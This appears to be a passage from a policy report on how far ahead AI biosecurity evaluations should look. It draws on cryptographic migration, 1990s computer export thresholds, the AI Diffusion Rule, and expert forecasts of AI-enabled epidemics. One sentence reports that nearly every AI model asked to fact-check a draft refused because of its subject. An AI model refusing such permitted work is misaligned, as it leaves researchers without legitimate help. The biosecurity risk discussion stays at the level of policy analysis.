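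CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, concludes that the attack doesn't threaten the standards in practice. At the key sizes in use, it takes vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far out of reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also writes that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. The attack matters because the computation it needs grows more slowly with key size. In an invented example, one attack on a key of size n takes 2^n steps and another takes 2^((log₂ n)³). The second takes far more steps at n = 256 (2^512 against 2^256) but far fewer at n = 4,096 (2^1,728 against 2^4,096). Longer keys are therefore a less reliable remedy if the attack improves, and CIRG expects improvements soon.

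Two days later, American security agencies disclosed that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their migration at once. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that their researchers had found these weaknesses, which are separate from those in the lattice papers. No one has publicly broken any encryption in use.

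The companies have not disclosed which algorithms are affected, what an attack would cost or whether it needs a quantum computer. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that both have nevertheless brought their own migrations forward by years, to the first half of 2027, and will start with their most critical systems. The internet company Cloudflare brought its target forward from 2029 to 2027. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting a common type of elliptic-curve key when a certificate issuer uses it. NIST's October plan would have begun deprecating the same type of key almost four years later.

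Secrecy gives defenders time, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the new dates. Anyone could redo Lenstra and Verheul's calculation, but an organization that wants to know whether 2027 is early enough now has to trust two companies and the government. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it was confident in its post-quantum standards and called for an urgent re-evaluation of projections given what AI can now do.

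Cloudflare and the AI companies could bring their dates forward quickly because a replacement already existed. They also have ways to limit the damage if the replacement fails. A hybrid system uses an old and a new algorithm together, so an attacker has to break both. gHale compares this to putting two padlocks on a door. CIRG recommends combining algorithms that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that their owners can swap algorithms quickly. That would reduce y for every future surprise, without anyone having to predict it.

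### Copied messages and saved advice

Part of this reasoning applies to AI uplift. People can save a chatbot's answer just as a spy saves an encrypted message, and nobody can recall a downloaded model. Defences are slow to develop in both fields. Work on screening DNA orders, for example, has taken 17 years. Here, x could be the number of years a piece of advice stays useful, y the time needed to control a new laboratory machine, and z the time until that machine goes on sale.

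But x + y > z is the wrong test for advice of this kind. Someone with a copied message needs only the computer, so no later defence can help once it exists, whereas someone with saved advice still has to obtain the machine and the DNA, and a supplier can refuse. If effective controls are in force before the machine goes on sale, they work against advice of any age, so x drops out and the danger arises only when y > z. With the earlier numbers, a seven-year migration leaves some encrypted data exposed, but a seven-year effort to control the machine finishes eight years before the machine arrives. The full inequality applies only if nothing else stands between the advice and the harm.

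Either version gives an evaluator a reason to choose one horizon over another. Someone has to look at least as far ahead as the time it takes to build the defence. The latest American DNA screening rules will have taken about two and a half years, from the order in May 2025 until they are fully in force in October 2027. If the next set of rules takes as long, officials who start considering a new machine a year before it goes on sale would be late.

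The difficulty of an attack is much easier to measure in cryptography than in biology. Cryptographers can estimate that a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work to break as the current record, without breaking one. Active Site's trial did not establish whether AI helped novices or hindered them. Some parts of a biological attack, such as the DNA, have a price, but no formula gives the number of attempts a beginner will need. Cryptographers base their estimates on the best published attack, however, so the work actually required could be lower, as it was for SHA-1 in 2005 and for the undisclosed weaknesses of 2026.

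Cryptographers can also add a large safety margin for a comparatively small increase in computing. Doubling an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the work needed to break it with non-quantum computers by about a billion, while legitimate users need less than ten times as much computing. An AI developer can't reduce the usefulness of a model's advice to attackers by a similar factor while keeping it almost as useful to biologists.

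Mistaken caution does less harm in cryptography than in AI. If nobody ever builds a capable quantum computer, the US government will have spent money early (the White House estimated $7.1 billion for 2025 to 2035), but its messages will still get through. Researchers lose useful answers when an AI developer blocks biology questions because of a future machine that nobody ends up building.

Switching to a new algorithm protects everything people send afterwards, but no one can replace a published fact about a pathogen. If better tools make that fact more dangerous, governments can still restrict the tools and materials, but not the knowledge.

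## Export controls on computers and AI models

Export controls let a government restrict who abroad can buy certain tools, even when it can't restrict knowledge. A company has to apply for a licence to sell a controlled item abroad, and officials then consider the item, the country, the buyer and the intended use. Many controlled items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. A fast computer, for example, can forecast the weather or help improve a nuclear weapon.

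In the 1990s the United States required exporters to get a licence to sell computers above a published speed threshold to certain countries. This rule was easy to apply, but the threshold soon became outdated because ordinary computers kept getting faster. From February 1994 the government classed computers above 1,500 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) as supercomputers. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which is four to eight times the 1994 supercomputer threshold.

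People in the industry had expected this. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which did not represent the main panel's views, described fixed supercomputer thresholds as obsolete. In February 1993 an employee of the computer maker Silicon Graphics asked President Clinton to raise the limit, because her company's workstations already exceeded it.

### The range in which a threshold works

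The Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored a study of where the threshold should be. The study, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), argued that controls on computers make sense only if important military problems require fast computers, countries of concern have the skills to work on those problems, and governments can keep those computers from these countries.

These conditions set a lower and an upper limit on a useful threshold. The lower limit is the speed of the fastest computer that countries of concern can build, or can buy without anyone being able to track it. A threshold below this limit burdens exporters without denying anything to anyone. The upper limit depends on the military applications. Goodman and colleagues asked people who worked on these applications to name the smallest computer they could manage with. If the threshold is higher than that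 minimum, a foreign government can buy a sufficient computer without a licence.

The minimum computing power needed to design an advanced weapon can be surprisingly low. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer. By 1995 a government could easily buy that much computing power, so export controls on computers could no longer stop anyone from designing such an aircraft, though a lack of factories and expertise still could.

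To judge whether a computer was controllable, Goodman and colleagues considered its size, its price, the number sold, how easily owners could upgrade it, and whether resellers sold it. They thought markets matured within two years of a product's release, so the machines introduced in 1995 indicated roughly what would be uncontrollable in 1997. They found one group of military research applications whose computing requirements began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational uses, such as battlefield surveillance, whose requirements began at about 10,000.

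| Date | Fastest uncontrollable computer | Groups of applications that begin above it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,000–5,000 MTOPS | Research and operations |
| Late 1996 or 1997 | About 7,500 MTOPS | Operations |
| Before 2000 | Over 16,000 MTOPS | Neither |

By this forecast, any threshold chosen in 1995 to protect either group would fail within five years. The minimum requirements also tend to fall, because better software gets the same result from a slower computer. New applications appear at the top of the range, but nobody can predict how important they will be. Goodman and colleagues therefore recommended a review at least every 12 months. They thought they could project the trends a year or 18 months ahead, but were less sure about longer periods.

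An update of the study three years later, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker. Many military applications used fast computers, but it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern was likely to pursue, and that would be made much easier by a computer whose export could still be controlled.

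### Thresholds based on next year's products

The table lists the main changes, mostly as McLoughlin and Fergusson report them. The first two rows show the general definition of a supercomputer. The others give the level above which civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China needed a licence.

| Announced or adopted | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
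| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

From 1996 to 2002 the threshold rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. Military buyers had a lower threshold until August 2000. In 1996 it was 2,000 MTOPS.

The 1996 levels came partly from the Stanford study. Officials set the civilian threshold at 7,000 MTOPS, about the level Goodman and colleagues expected to be uncontrollable by 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, found that officials could not explain the military threshold of 2,000 MTOPS, which was less than half the level Goodman and colleagues considered already uncontrollable. GAO also thought the study lacked evidence. For example, the study's estimate of how many units could be sold before they became hard to track ranged from 200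 to several thousand.

In 1999 the government used manufacturers' forecasts to set new thresholds, or at least arrived at similar numbers. The thresholds were 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers and 12,300 for civilian ones. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) notes that these roughly matched the estimated speeds of computers with four and eight Pentium processors due on the market in July 2000, which were 6,250 and 12,251 MTOPS. Under a 1997 law, exporters had to notify the government before selling computers above a certain speed to these countries. Any increase in that level took effect only six months after the president had justified it to Congress, so a level based on computers already on sale would have been out of date by the time it took effect.

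The manufacturers' forecasts were wrong in both directions. In October 1999 they expected Intel's next processor, Willamette, to run at 1 GHz in late 2000, but it came out in November 2000 at up to 1.5 GHz. In 2005 the United States and its partners based a threshold for computer software and technology on the chips that manufacturers expected to be producing at the end of 2007. The official example was a dual-core Itanium at 4 GHz. The fastest Itanium on sale at the end of 2007 ran at 1.66 GHz, and no later one came near 4 GHz. The manufacturers also had a commercial interest in high forecasts, since a higher threshold meant they needed fewer export licences.

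These errors were tolerable because the horizon was short and officials could correct the number at the next review. An evaluator who wanted to include next year's laboratory equipment could likewise consider products that suppliers have announced, but would have the same reason to be wary of the suppliers' estimates.

### Clusters and the new measure

The forecasts of processor speed did not account for a bigger change, which was that users were learning to link many cheap computers into a cluster to work on one problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that by May 1999 people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The threshold announced in August 2000 was 28,000 MTOPS, so a buyer who could not get a licence for one fast machine could legally buy enough slow ones to build a cluster. GAO concluded that the export control system was ineffective. Officials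 at Los Alamos National Laboratory added that a cluster is harder to operate than to build, so the controls still caused some inconvenience.

Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that they had given clusters little attention in 1995. They forecast over 16,000 MTOPS for the end of the decade, which was somewhat high for a server with eight Pentium processors and far too low for a cluster. As with quantum computers, following the hardware was not enough to make an accurate forecast.

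When President Clinton left office in January 2001, he favoured ending the controls because he thought there was no meaningful standard to base them on, but the 1997 law kept them in place. The government eventually changed the measure used in the controls instead, in agreement with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods.

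The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains the new score, called Adjusted Peak Performance. The score counts only high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, because the old formula had overstated the scientific value of mass-market chips by up to a factor of two. It multiplies that count by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and suit some military work especially well, and by 0.3 for other processors. A vector machine therefore reached the new threshold of 0.75 at about 0.83 trillion operations per second (0.75 ÷ 0.9), while other machines reached it at 2.5 trillion (0.75 ÷ 0.3).

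The new formula targeted rarer machines, but it also loosened the control. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that 28 of the 29 computers the Commerce Department had licensed with extensive conditions since the 2002 increase would no longer need a licence. GAO could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75 over the other levels they considered. The Defense Department replied that computers last only three to six years, so many of those already exported were becoming obsolete. GAO answered that computers considered obsolete in the United States may still be useful to foreign militaries.

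Even with the better measure, the threshold became outdated. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) raised it in line with another Wassenaar agreement, and the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) records a further increase.

### What the law asks about the future

American law has a test, called foreign availability, for whether an export control has become pointless. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security recommends a finding of foreign availability when a product about as good as the American one "is available-in-fact" to the destination country from foreign suppliers, in quantities large enough to make the American control ineffective.

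The test is worded in the present tense, so a foreign product due next year does not meet it, even if its arrival is certain. As a result, a control tends to stay in place until it has already failed.

GAO applied the test to computers in a second report of September 1998, on national security issues and foreign availability. It found that countries such as Russia and China could not freely get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. American companies dominated the market, and Japan and Germany had similar controls. The most capable computers that officials could confirm in China, India and Russia ran at roughly 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS. Yet three years earlier, Goodman and colleagues had put the level below which exports could not be controlled at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS.

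These findings are compatible because GAO asked whether foreign companies sold such computers, while Goodman and colleagues asked whether anyone could keep track of the American ones. The Commerce Department preferred the broader question and dismissed foreign availability as a "Cold War concept". But the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency pointed out that the broader question has a weakness, because the United States helps create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. Removing a control because a product is widespread makes the product more widespread, much as a leading AI developer influences the rivals it compares itself with.

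The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires federal agencies to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already covered by certain other controls. Under the section of the U.S. Code titled *Requirements to Identify and Control the Export of Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, agencies must consider how these technologies are developing abroad, how controls may affect their development in the United States, and how well controls would limit their spread.

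| | Foreign availability | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Can the country get a comparable item now? | How is the technology developing abroad? |
| Effect of the control | Is it ineffective now? | Would it limit the spread, and what may it do to American development? |
| Horizon | None | Not specified |

The Act lets officials control something before anybody sells it. In 2021 the Commerce Department used this power to control certain software that runs DNA synthesizers, well before machines that make gene-length DNA were forecast to arrive. But the Act doesn't specify how many years ahead to look, or what to do if a control would slow foreign competitors a little and American companies a lot. Two officials could apply the same criteria to the same technology and disagree because one was thinking of next year and the other of 2035.

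### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned the export of advanced chips, but it also introduced the first American export control on AI model weights.

The control applied to the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. A developer would have needed a licence to send these weights to most countries, for example to run the model in a data centre there. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries had an exemption for many destinations. The control did not cover letting foreign customers use the model over the internet, because the weights are not sent abroad.

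The rule did not restrict open-weight models. The department judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being, and export regulations generally don't cover published information. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model, so the effective threshold would rise if open-weight models exceeded it.

This applies the lower limit of Goodman and colleagues to AI models. The best open-weight model replaces the fastest uncontrollable computer as the level below which licensing is pointless. When the rule came out, one of the largest open-weight models was Meta's Llama 3.1, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. The threshold was 2.6 times as high. If training runs triple in size every year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, open models would reach that threshold in less than 11 months. With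 a movable threshold, officials don't have to publish a new number each time open models catch up.

The rule had no equivalent of the upper limit, since it did not specify a dangerous ability and the least computation that would produce it. That minimum falls as training methods improve. If efficiency also triples every year, a model that matches the 10^26 model of January 2025 would need only about 1.1 × 10^25 operations two years later, and its developer could export it freely. The rule automatically raised the threshold as open models grew, but had no provision for lowering it as training became more efficient. Over time, it would have covered the largest models but could have missed smaller dangerous ones.

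On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Officials in the new administration argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with the many countries placed in a lower tier. Developers never had to apply for a licence under the rule to export model weights. The voluntary review that the White House planned in August 2026 concerns testing models, not permission to export their weights.

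Controls on AI chips began before the rule and did not depend on it. It has been hard to choose a technical measure for them, as it was for the controls of the 1990s. In October 2022 the department restricted sales to China based partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions that had slower connections, and a year later the department dropped that criterion and relied on processing performance. In January 2026 the department relaxed its policy and began considering sales of some more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case.

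### How much time a control can gain

Goodman and colleagues saw value in controlling computers even though they forecast that the thresholds would fail. They thought a country gains if its adversaries get a technology only "at greater cost, effort, delay, and uncertainty". On this view, a control is meant to gain time, and its value depends on how much time it gains and what people do with it. The history of the thresholds seems to support the opposing argument, that a control is pointless if everyone will have the item in a few years. The similar argument about open-weight models is that later ones will supersede today's.

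Their numbers allow a rough estimate. Suppose an application needs a computer of speed M, the fastest uncontrollable computer has speed L, and L doubles every d years. A control that works perfectly above L then delays the application by

d × log₂(M ÷ L) years

In mid-1995 L was about 4,500 MTOPS. The forecast of 16,000 by the end of the decade implies that L would double about every two and a half years. If clusters count, L reached 70,000 by May 1999, doubling about every year.

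| Speed the application needs | Delay without clusters | Delay with clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 MTOPS | 1.6 years | 8 months |
| 10,000 MTOPS | 2.9 years | 14 months |
| 40,000 MTOPS | 7.9 years | 3.2 years |

The true figures probably lie between the columns, because clusters were harder to use than a single machine with the same score. The delay is long only for applications far above the uncontrollable level. Controlling those just above it gains little time and affects the most customers.

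There is little direct evidence of how much time export controls have gained. In 1998, GAO cited observers who believed that Russia was 3 to 10 years behind the West in developing computers, but Russia also had economic problems and few customers, so the controls can explain only part of the gap. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which countries of concern secretly acquired and used Western supercomputers during the Cold War. Doing so became easier afterwards. IBM's subsidiary for Eastern Europe and Asia pleaded guilty to violating export laws and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million after 17 computers had gone to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

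How much a delay matters also depends on what else the buyer has. A 1998 Department of Energy study, summarized by GAO, found that a country making its first simple nuclear weapons could manage with personal computers, and that China stood to gain most from faster ones, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. India and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998, and the new data may have made computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS more useful for their weapons work. Officials had already set a threshold that let civilian buyers in both countries import such computers without a licence. A new laboratory machine could similarly make an old AI model more dangerous.

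The cost to exporters is also uncertain. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate of $9.3 billion a year, but that covers the whole Cold War control system. Later figures suggest a smaller burden for computers alone. American companies told GAO in 1998 that they had lost no sales in countries such as Russia and China to foreign competitors, though this excludes sales that never took place because a company was refused a licence or didn't apply. In 2004 China bought $780 million of American computers and components, about 3% of all such exports. Computer export licences had already fallen from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, after the threshold went up.

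An outdated threshold also wastes officials' time. In January 2002 the government had a backlog of about 700 visits to check how foreign buyers were using their computers. Some of those computers were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

The government made little use of the time it did gain. In 2000 GAO recommended that the Defense Department work out what countermeasures it would need once other countries had fast computers, but by 2006 the executive branch still had not carried out the recommendation. Delay without preparation only postpones the harm, though even that has some value if the adversary's needs or government change in the meantime.

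The available time is shorter for AI models. A control on a model's weights can hold back foreign users only until another developer publishes an equally good model, and by most estimates open models trail the best closed ones by three to ten months. The latest American policy on DNA screening takes 340 days to phase in, so even a perfectly enforced control on weights would probably stop having an effect before a defence of that kind was ready, unless officials had started work on it before the model existed.

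## Expert forecasts and published proposals for forward-looking evaluation

No AI-assisted epidemic is known to have happened, so nobody can check forecasts of one against events, as officials who set export thresholds could check theirs against the computers that later went on sale. Developers and governments still have to decide what a worrying test result means for the public. Some researchers have asked experts for an overall estimate, and others have calculated one from separate factors. Other publications propose what evaluators should state or do, including about the future.

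### A survey about the year 2028

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study, then the largest survey of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. The participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Twenty-seven of the experts had both biosecurity and laboratory experience, and 78% had a doctorate. Some of the experts came from workshops on AI and biosecurity, which probably attract people who already worry about the subject. But the superforecasters, whom the institute invited for their outstanding results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, gave similar answers.

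In a Forecasting Research Institute study, all participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then made conditional forecasts of how that risk would change if AI had each of 13 possible capabilities. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's memo on the study, explains that these forecasts assume AI achieved the test results in the first quarter of 2026.

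| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The troubleshooting test, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. Answering them seems a smaller achievement than enabling half of all non-experts to make a live virus, yet it raised the median estimate more. Perhaps the experts thought that a model able to answer them would also help skilled people. The difference may also be noise, so it would be unwise to rely on the second digit of any of these numbers.

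In the experts' forecasts, safeguards removed almost 90% of the increase (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). But the experts were judging a strong package in which governments would require the most advanced models to stay closed, developers would protect those models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the major economies would legally require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. In late 2026, developers still publish open-weight models that are a few months behind the best closed ones, and the new American screening policy binds only buyers with federal funding. The 0.4% estimate therefore applies to a world with stronger protections than today's.

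The survey covered two to three years, from a test result in early 2026 to an epidemic in 2028. A participant who expected cheaper DNA or better laboratory equipment by 2028 could account for that in their forecast. But readers can't tell from a single percentage what equipment the participant had in mind, or how much of the risk they attributed to it.

### A capability that arrived early

The experts also estimated when AI would reach these capabilities, and most answers fell between 2030 and 2040. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team of virologists by April 2025. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median participant had not expected this until after 2030. AI had probably also reached a second capability, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

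The forecasts were therefore wrong by at least five years on the question that was easiest to check. The early result also has an awkward consequence for the risk estimates. A consistent forecaster's overall estimate is an average of two conditional ones, weighted by the probability *p* that the condition holds:

overall risk = p × (risk if it holds) + (1 − p) × (risk if it does not)

A forecaster whose estimate is 0.3% overall, and 1.5% if AI matches the virologists, must put *p*, the probability of that match, at 20% or less, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. The medians of a group may not satisfy this limit exactly. Once o3 had matched the virologists, *p* was 100%, and the forecaster's overall estimate should have risen to 1.5%.

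There is little sign that forecasters' estimates rose like this. Later in 2025, Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people for the forecasts about the Active Site trial. The median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The comparison is loose because the two groups had different mixes of experts and superforecasters, but it suggests that people's conditional forecasts poorly predict what they will believe once the condition is met.

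One possible innocent explanation is that, before any model passed the test, people imagined that a model able to pass it could do much else. Once a real model passed, they could see what it still couldn't do, and the test seemed less significant. But developers who revise a threshold after a model crosses it can offer the same explanation, and thezvi's objection to that practice applies here too. An outsider can't easily tell whether the forecasters had learned something or had got used to the capability.

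The Active Site forecasts were wrong in the opposite direction, overestimating how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. Participants in the first survey had expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test. No single correction, such as making every predicted date earlier, would fix both errors.

Expertise in virology didn't seem to make forecasts more accurate. The median virologist expected 30% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, while superforecasters expected 8% and 16%. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The groups of forecasters were small enough for chance to explain the difference between them, but the result doesn't support the idea that virologists are best at predicting how novices will do.

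### Why the risk estimates are fragile

Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong, and they can't do that with an event this rare. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the true yearly risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%, so ten years without one would hardly help anyone choose between the two estimates. It would take about 250 such years to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1, and the technology would not stay the same for that long.

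Other industries have more data for estimating risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites an American aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. Engineers can support such a figure by testing parts separately and counting failures over many flights. Researchers who study biological attacks have only a few historical cases, and most are unlike the attack they are worried about.

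With so little data, people's prior views largely determine their answers. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Groups can also differ widely. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on an earlier tournament in which the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01%, and the median biorisk expert put it at 1%. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the medians were closer, at 0.8% and 3%. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute said on episode #200 of the 80,000 Hours podcast that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", so the estimates could be too high or too low.

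The estimates moved closer together after the Active Site participants learned the trial's result. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. But they had also seen one another's forecasts, and people who move towards the group will agree more whether or not the group is right.

Parry and colleagues also counted accidental releases as human-caused, including leaks from professional laboratories. AI help for novices would add little to that part of the risk. Two forecasters could therefore both give 0.3%, one out of worry about laboratory accidents and the other out of worry about terrorists, and they should react differently to an uplift result.

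Surveys also take experts' time, which makes them hard to repeat whenever a new model or machine comes out. Participants in the workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) discussed partly replacing experts with professional forecasters or with language models that simulate experts. Some doubted the simulated experts, but others found it promising that their estimates correlate highly with those of real experts. This correlation is only modest evidence of accuracy, because the real experts' forecasts for the virology test were off by at least five years. A simulated panel could produce forecasts every month, but this would help only if those forecasts reflected changes that the human experts had missed.

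### Converting a trial result into a yearly risk

An overall percentage hides the reasoning behind it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, instead multiplied six factors:

- the number of people with the education and money to try
- the share of them who could succeed in a laboratory
- the share who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as checks on DNA orders
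- the share who would want to cause an epidemic
- the chance that an attack would start one
- the number of deaths if it did

He considered only attackers working alone or in groups of up to five, and defined an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

Righetti then asked what would happen if a future AI system produced two test results. A randomized trial finds that AI enables 10 percentage points more people with science degrees to complete a demanding laboratory procedure within three months, and a panel of security experts judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. He estimated that, without new protections, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He valued the increase at about $100 billion.

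His 90% ranges are wide and overlap, running from 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and from 0.15% to 13% after it. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% before and 0.6% after.

The next table compares these results with those from the surveys. The definitions of an epidemic differ, so the increases are more comparable than the percentages.

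| Estimate | What AI is assumed to do | Yearly risk, before → after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Match the best virologists on a test | 0.3% → 1.5% | 5-fold |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Enable half of non-experts to make influenza | 0.3% → 1.25% | 4-fold |
| Parry and colleagues | Raise success in a repeat of the Active Site trial from 5% to 25% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 2-fold |
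| Righetti | Produce both of his test results | 0.15% → 1.0% | 7-fold |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% → 0.6% | 6-fold |

Righetti's 10-point gain has a much larger effect than the 20-point gain that Parry and colleagues asked about. This is partly because his scenario includes help with planning and a complete procedure, whereas Active Site's participants practised separate tasks. Even so, two developers with the same trial result could report very different risks if they converted it to risk differently.

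Righetti's estimate uses separate factors, so a reader can see where later technology would enter it, and he published a calculator for changing his assumptions. If cheaper equipment doubled the number of people who can afford to try, and nothing else changed, the annual risk would rise from 0.15% to 0.3% without AI and from 1.0% to 2.0% with AI. AI would still multiply the risk by about seven, but it would add 1.7 percentage points a year instead of 0.85.

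Equipment could also matter by saving time, because most would-be attackers give up. Righetti used past terrorist plots and a survey to estimate how long they persist, and compared this with how long people keep up diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. He concluded that about half drop out each time the effort doubles in length. Of those who persist for a month, 32% would still be trying after three months and 16% after six. By that estimate, a machine that cut a six-month project to three would double the number who last long enough to finish, even if it made no step easier. A trial of fixed length with paid participants would not show this effect.

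Righetti estimates what would happen if a system crossed his thresholds, but none of his six factors specifies when. He sets the other factors mostly at today's values, so if a system crosses the thresholds in 2030, someone will have to estimate those factors again. He does cite advice to update such forecasts regularly as evidence emerges.

### What published proposals ask evaluators to state

Three works propose what evaluators should report or do, though none is mainly about future technology. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist for what developers publish about chemical and biological benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Vaccaro and colleagues propose a framework for uplift trials with human participants. Ziosi and colleagues collect unsolved problems in managing AI risks and deliberately leave the solutions to others. The table compares these three works and Righetti's model on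 five questions about time.

| | STREAM checklist | Vaccaro and colleagues | Righetti | Ziosi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated baseline | Human baseline, no year | Existing tools, no year | Present risk | Describe the lack of a shared baseline as a problem |
| Horizon | "Near-term", length not given | Later versions of a model | Until a threshold is crossed | Not fixed |
| Other technologies | Not requested | Only software used with the model | Can enter through several factors | Mentioned as part of the general context |
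| Repeat testing | Not requested | Spot checks with human trials | Cites advice to update forecasts | Leave monitoring and review for later work |
| Triggers | Results that would rule a danger in or out | Uplift above a preset value | Specified test results | Discuss thresholds but set none |

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) announces a review of hundreds of papers on what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. The announcement contains no requirement on any of the five questions. As a small example of the downside of caution, Turner reports that when he set AI agents to check the facts in a draft, nearly every model he tried refused because of the subject, so he did the checking himself.

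### The baseline year and the horizon

Only the Oxford paper by Ziosi and colleagues treats the choice of baseline as a problem in its own right. They find that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models or competitors' models. They warn, citing Alaga and Chen, that shifting baselines can let total risk rise unnoticed. They leave open how to make results comparable while still detecting accumulated risk.

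Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as the advantage a model gives over documents, search engines and ordinary software that are already available. The definition doesn't specify a date for "already". This matters because search engines now write AI summaries, so a control group with "existing tools" in 2026 may be using a language model. The STREAM checklist for developers covers who was in a human baseline and how they performed, but not which year's tools they had. The standard's guidance on uplift trials does mention the changing internet.

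STREAM is more demanding about the future, asking whether a report predicts near-term performance and states what finding would prove its conclusions wrong. If a developer does both, outsiders can check its claims within months, which they can't do with the forecasts of epidemics. But the prediction is about scores, so a developer can satisfy the checklist by forecasting its next model's scores without considering what laboratories will be able to buy.

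The checklist also covers how long a developer allowed for interpreting its results before deployment. This can affect how far ahead the evaluation looks, because a team with two days to interpret the results is unlikely to consider equipment that might be available next year.

Ziosi and colleagues describe two established methods for looking further ahead. Scenario analysis extends current trends for the short term and uses imaginary but credible accounts for the long term. Robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks, tests each option against many possible futures to find one that works tolerably well in most of them. The second method suits technology whose arrival date is uncertain, because it doesn't require agreement on the date. But Ziosi and colleagues consider the usefulness of both methods for advanced AI largely untested, and someone still has to choose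 which futures to include.

They also find that developers often leave out the safety margins that the EU Code of Practice requires. These margins are another way to allow for future improvements, and they do not require predicting which improvement will come first.

### Assumptions about other technologies

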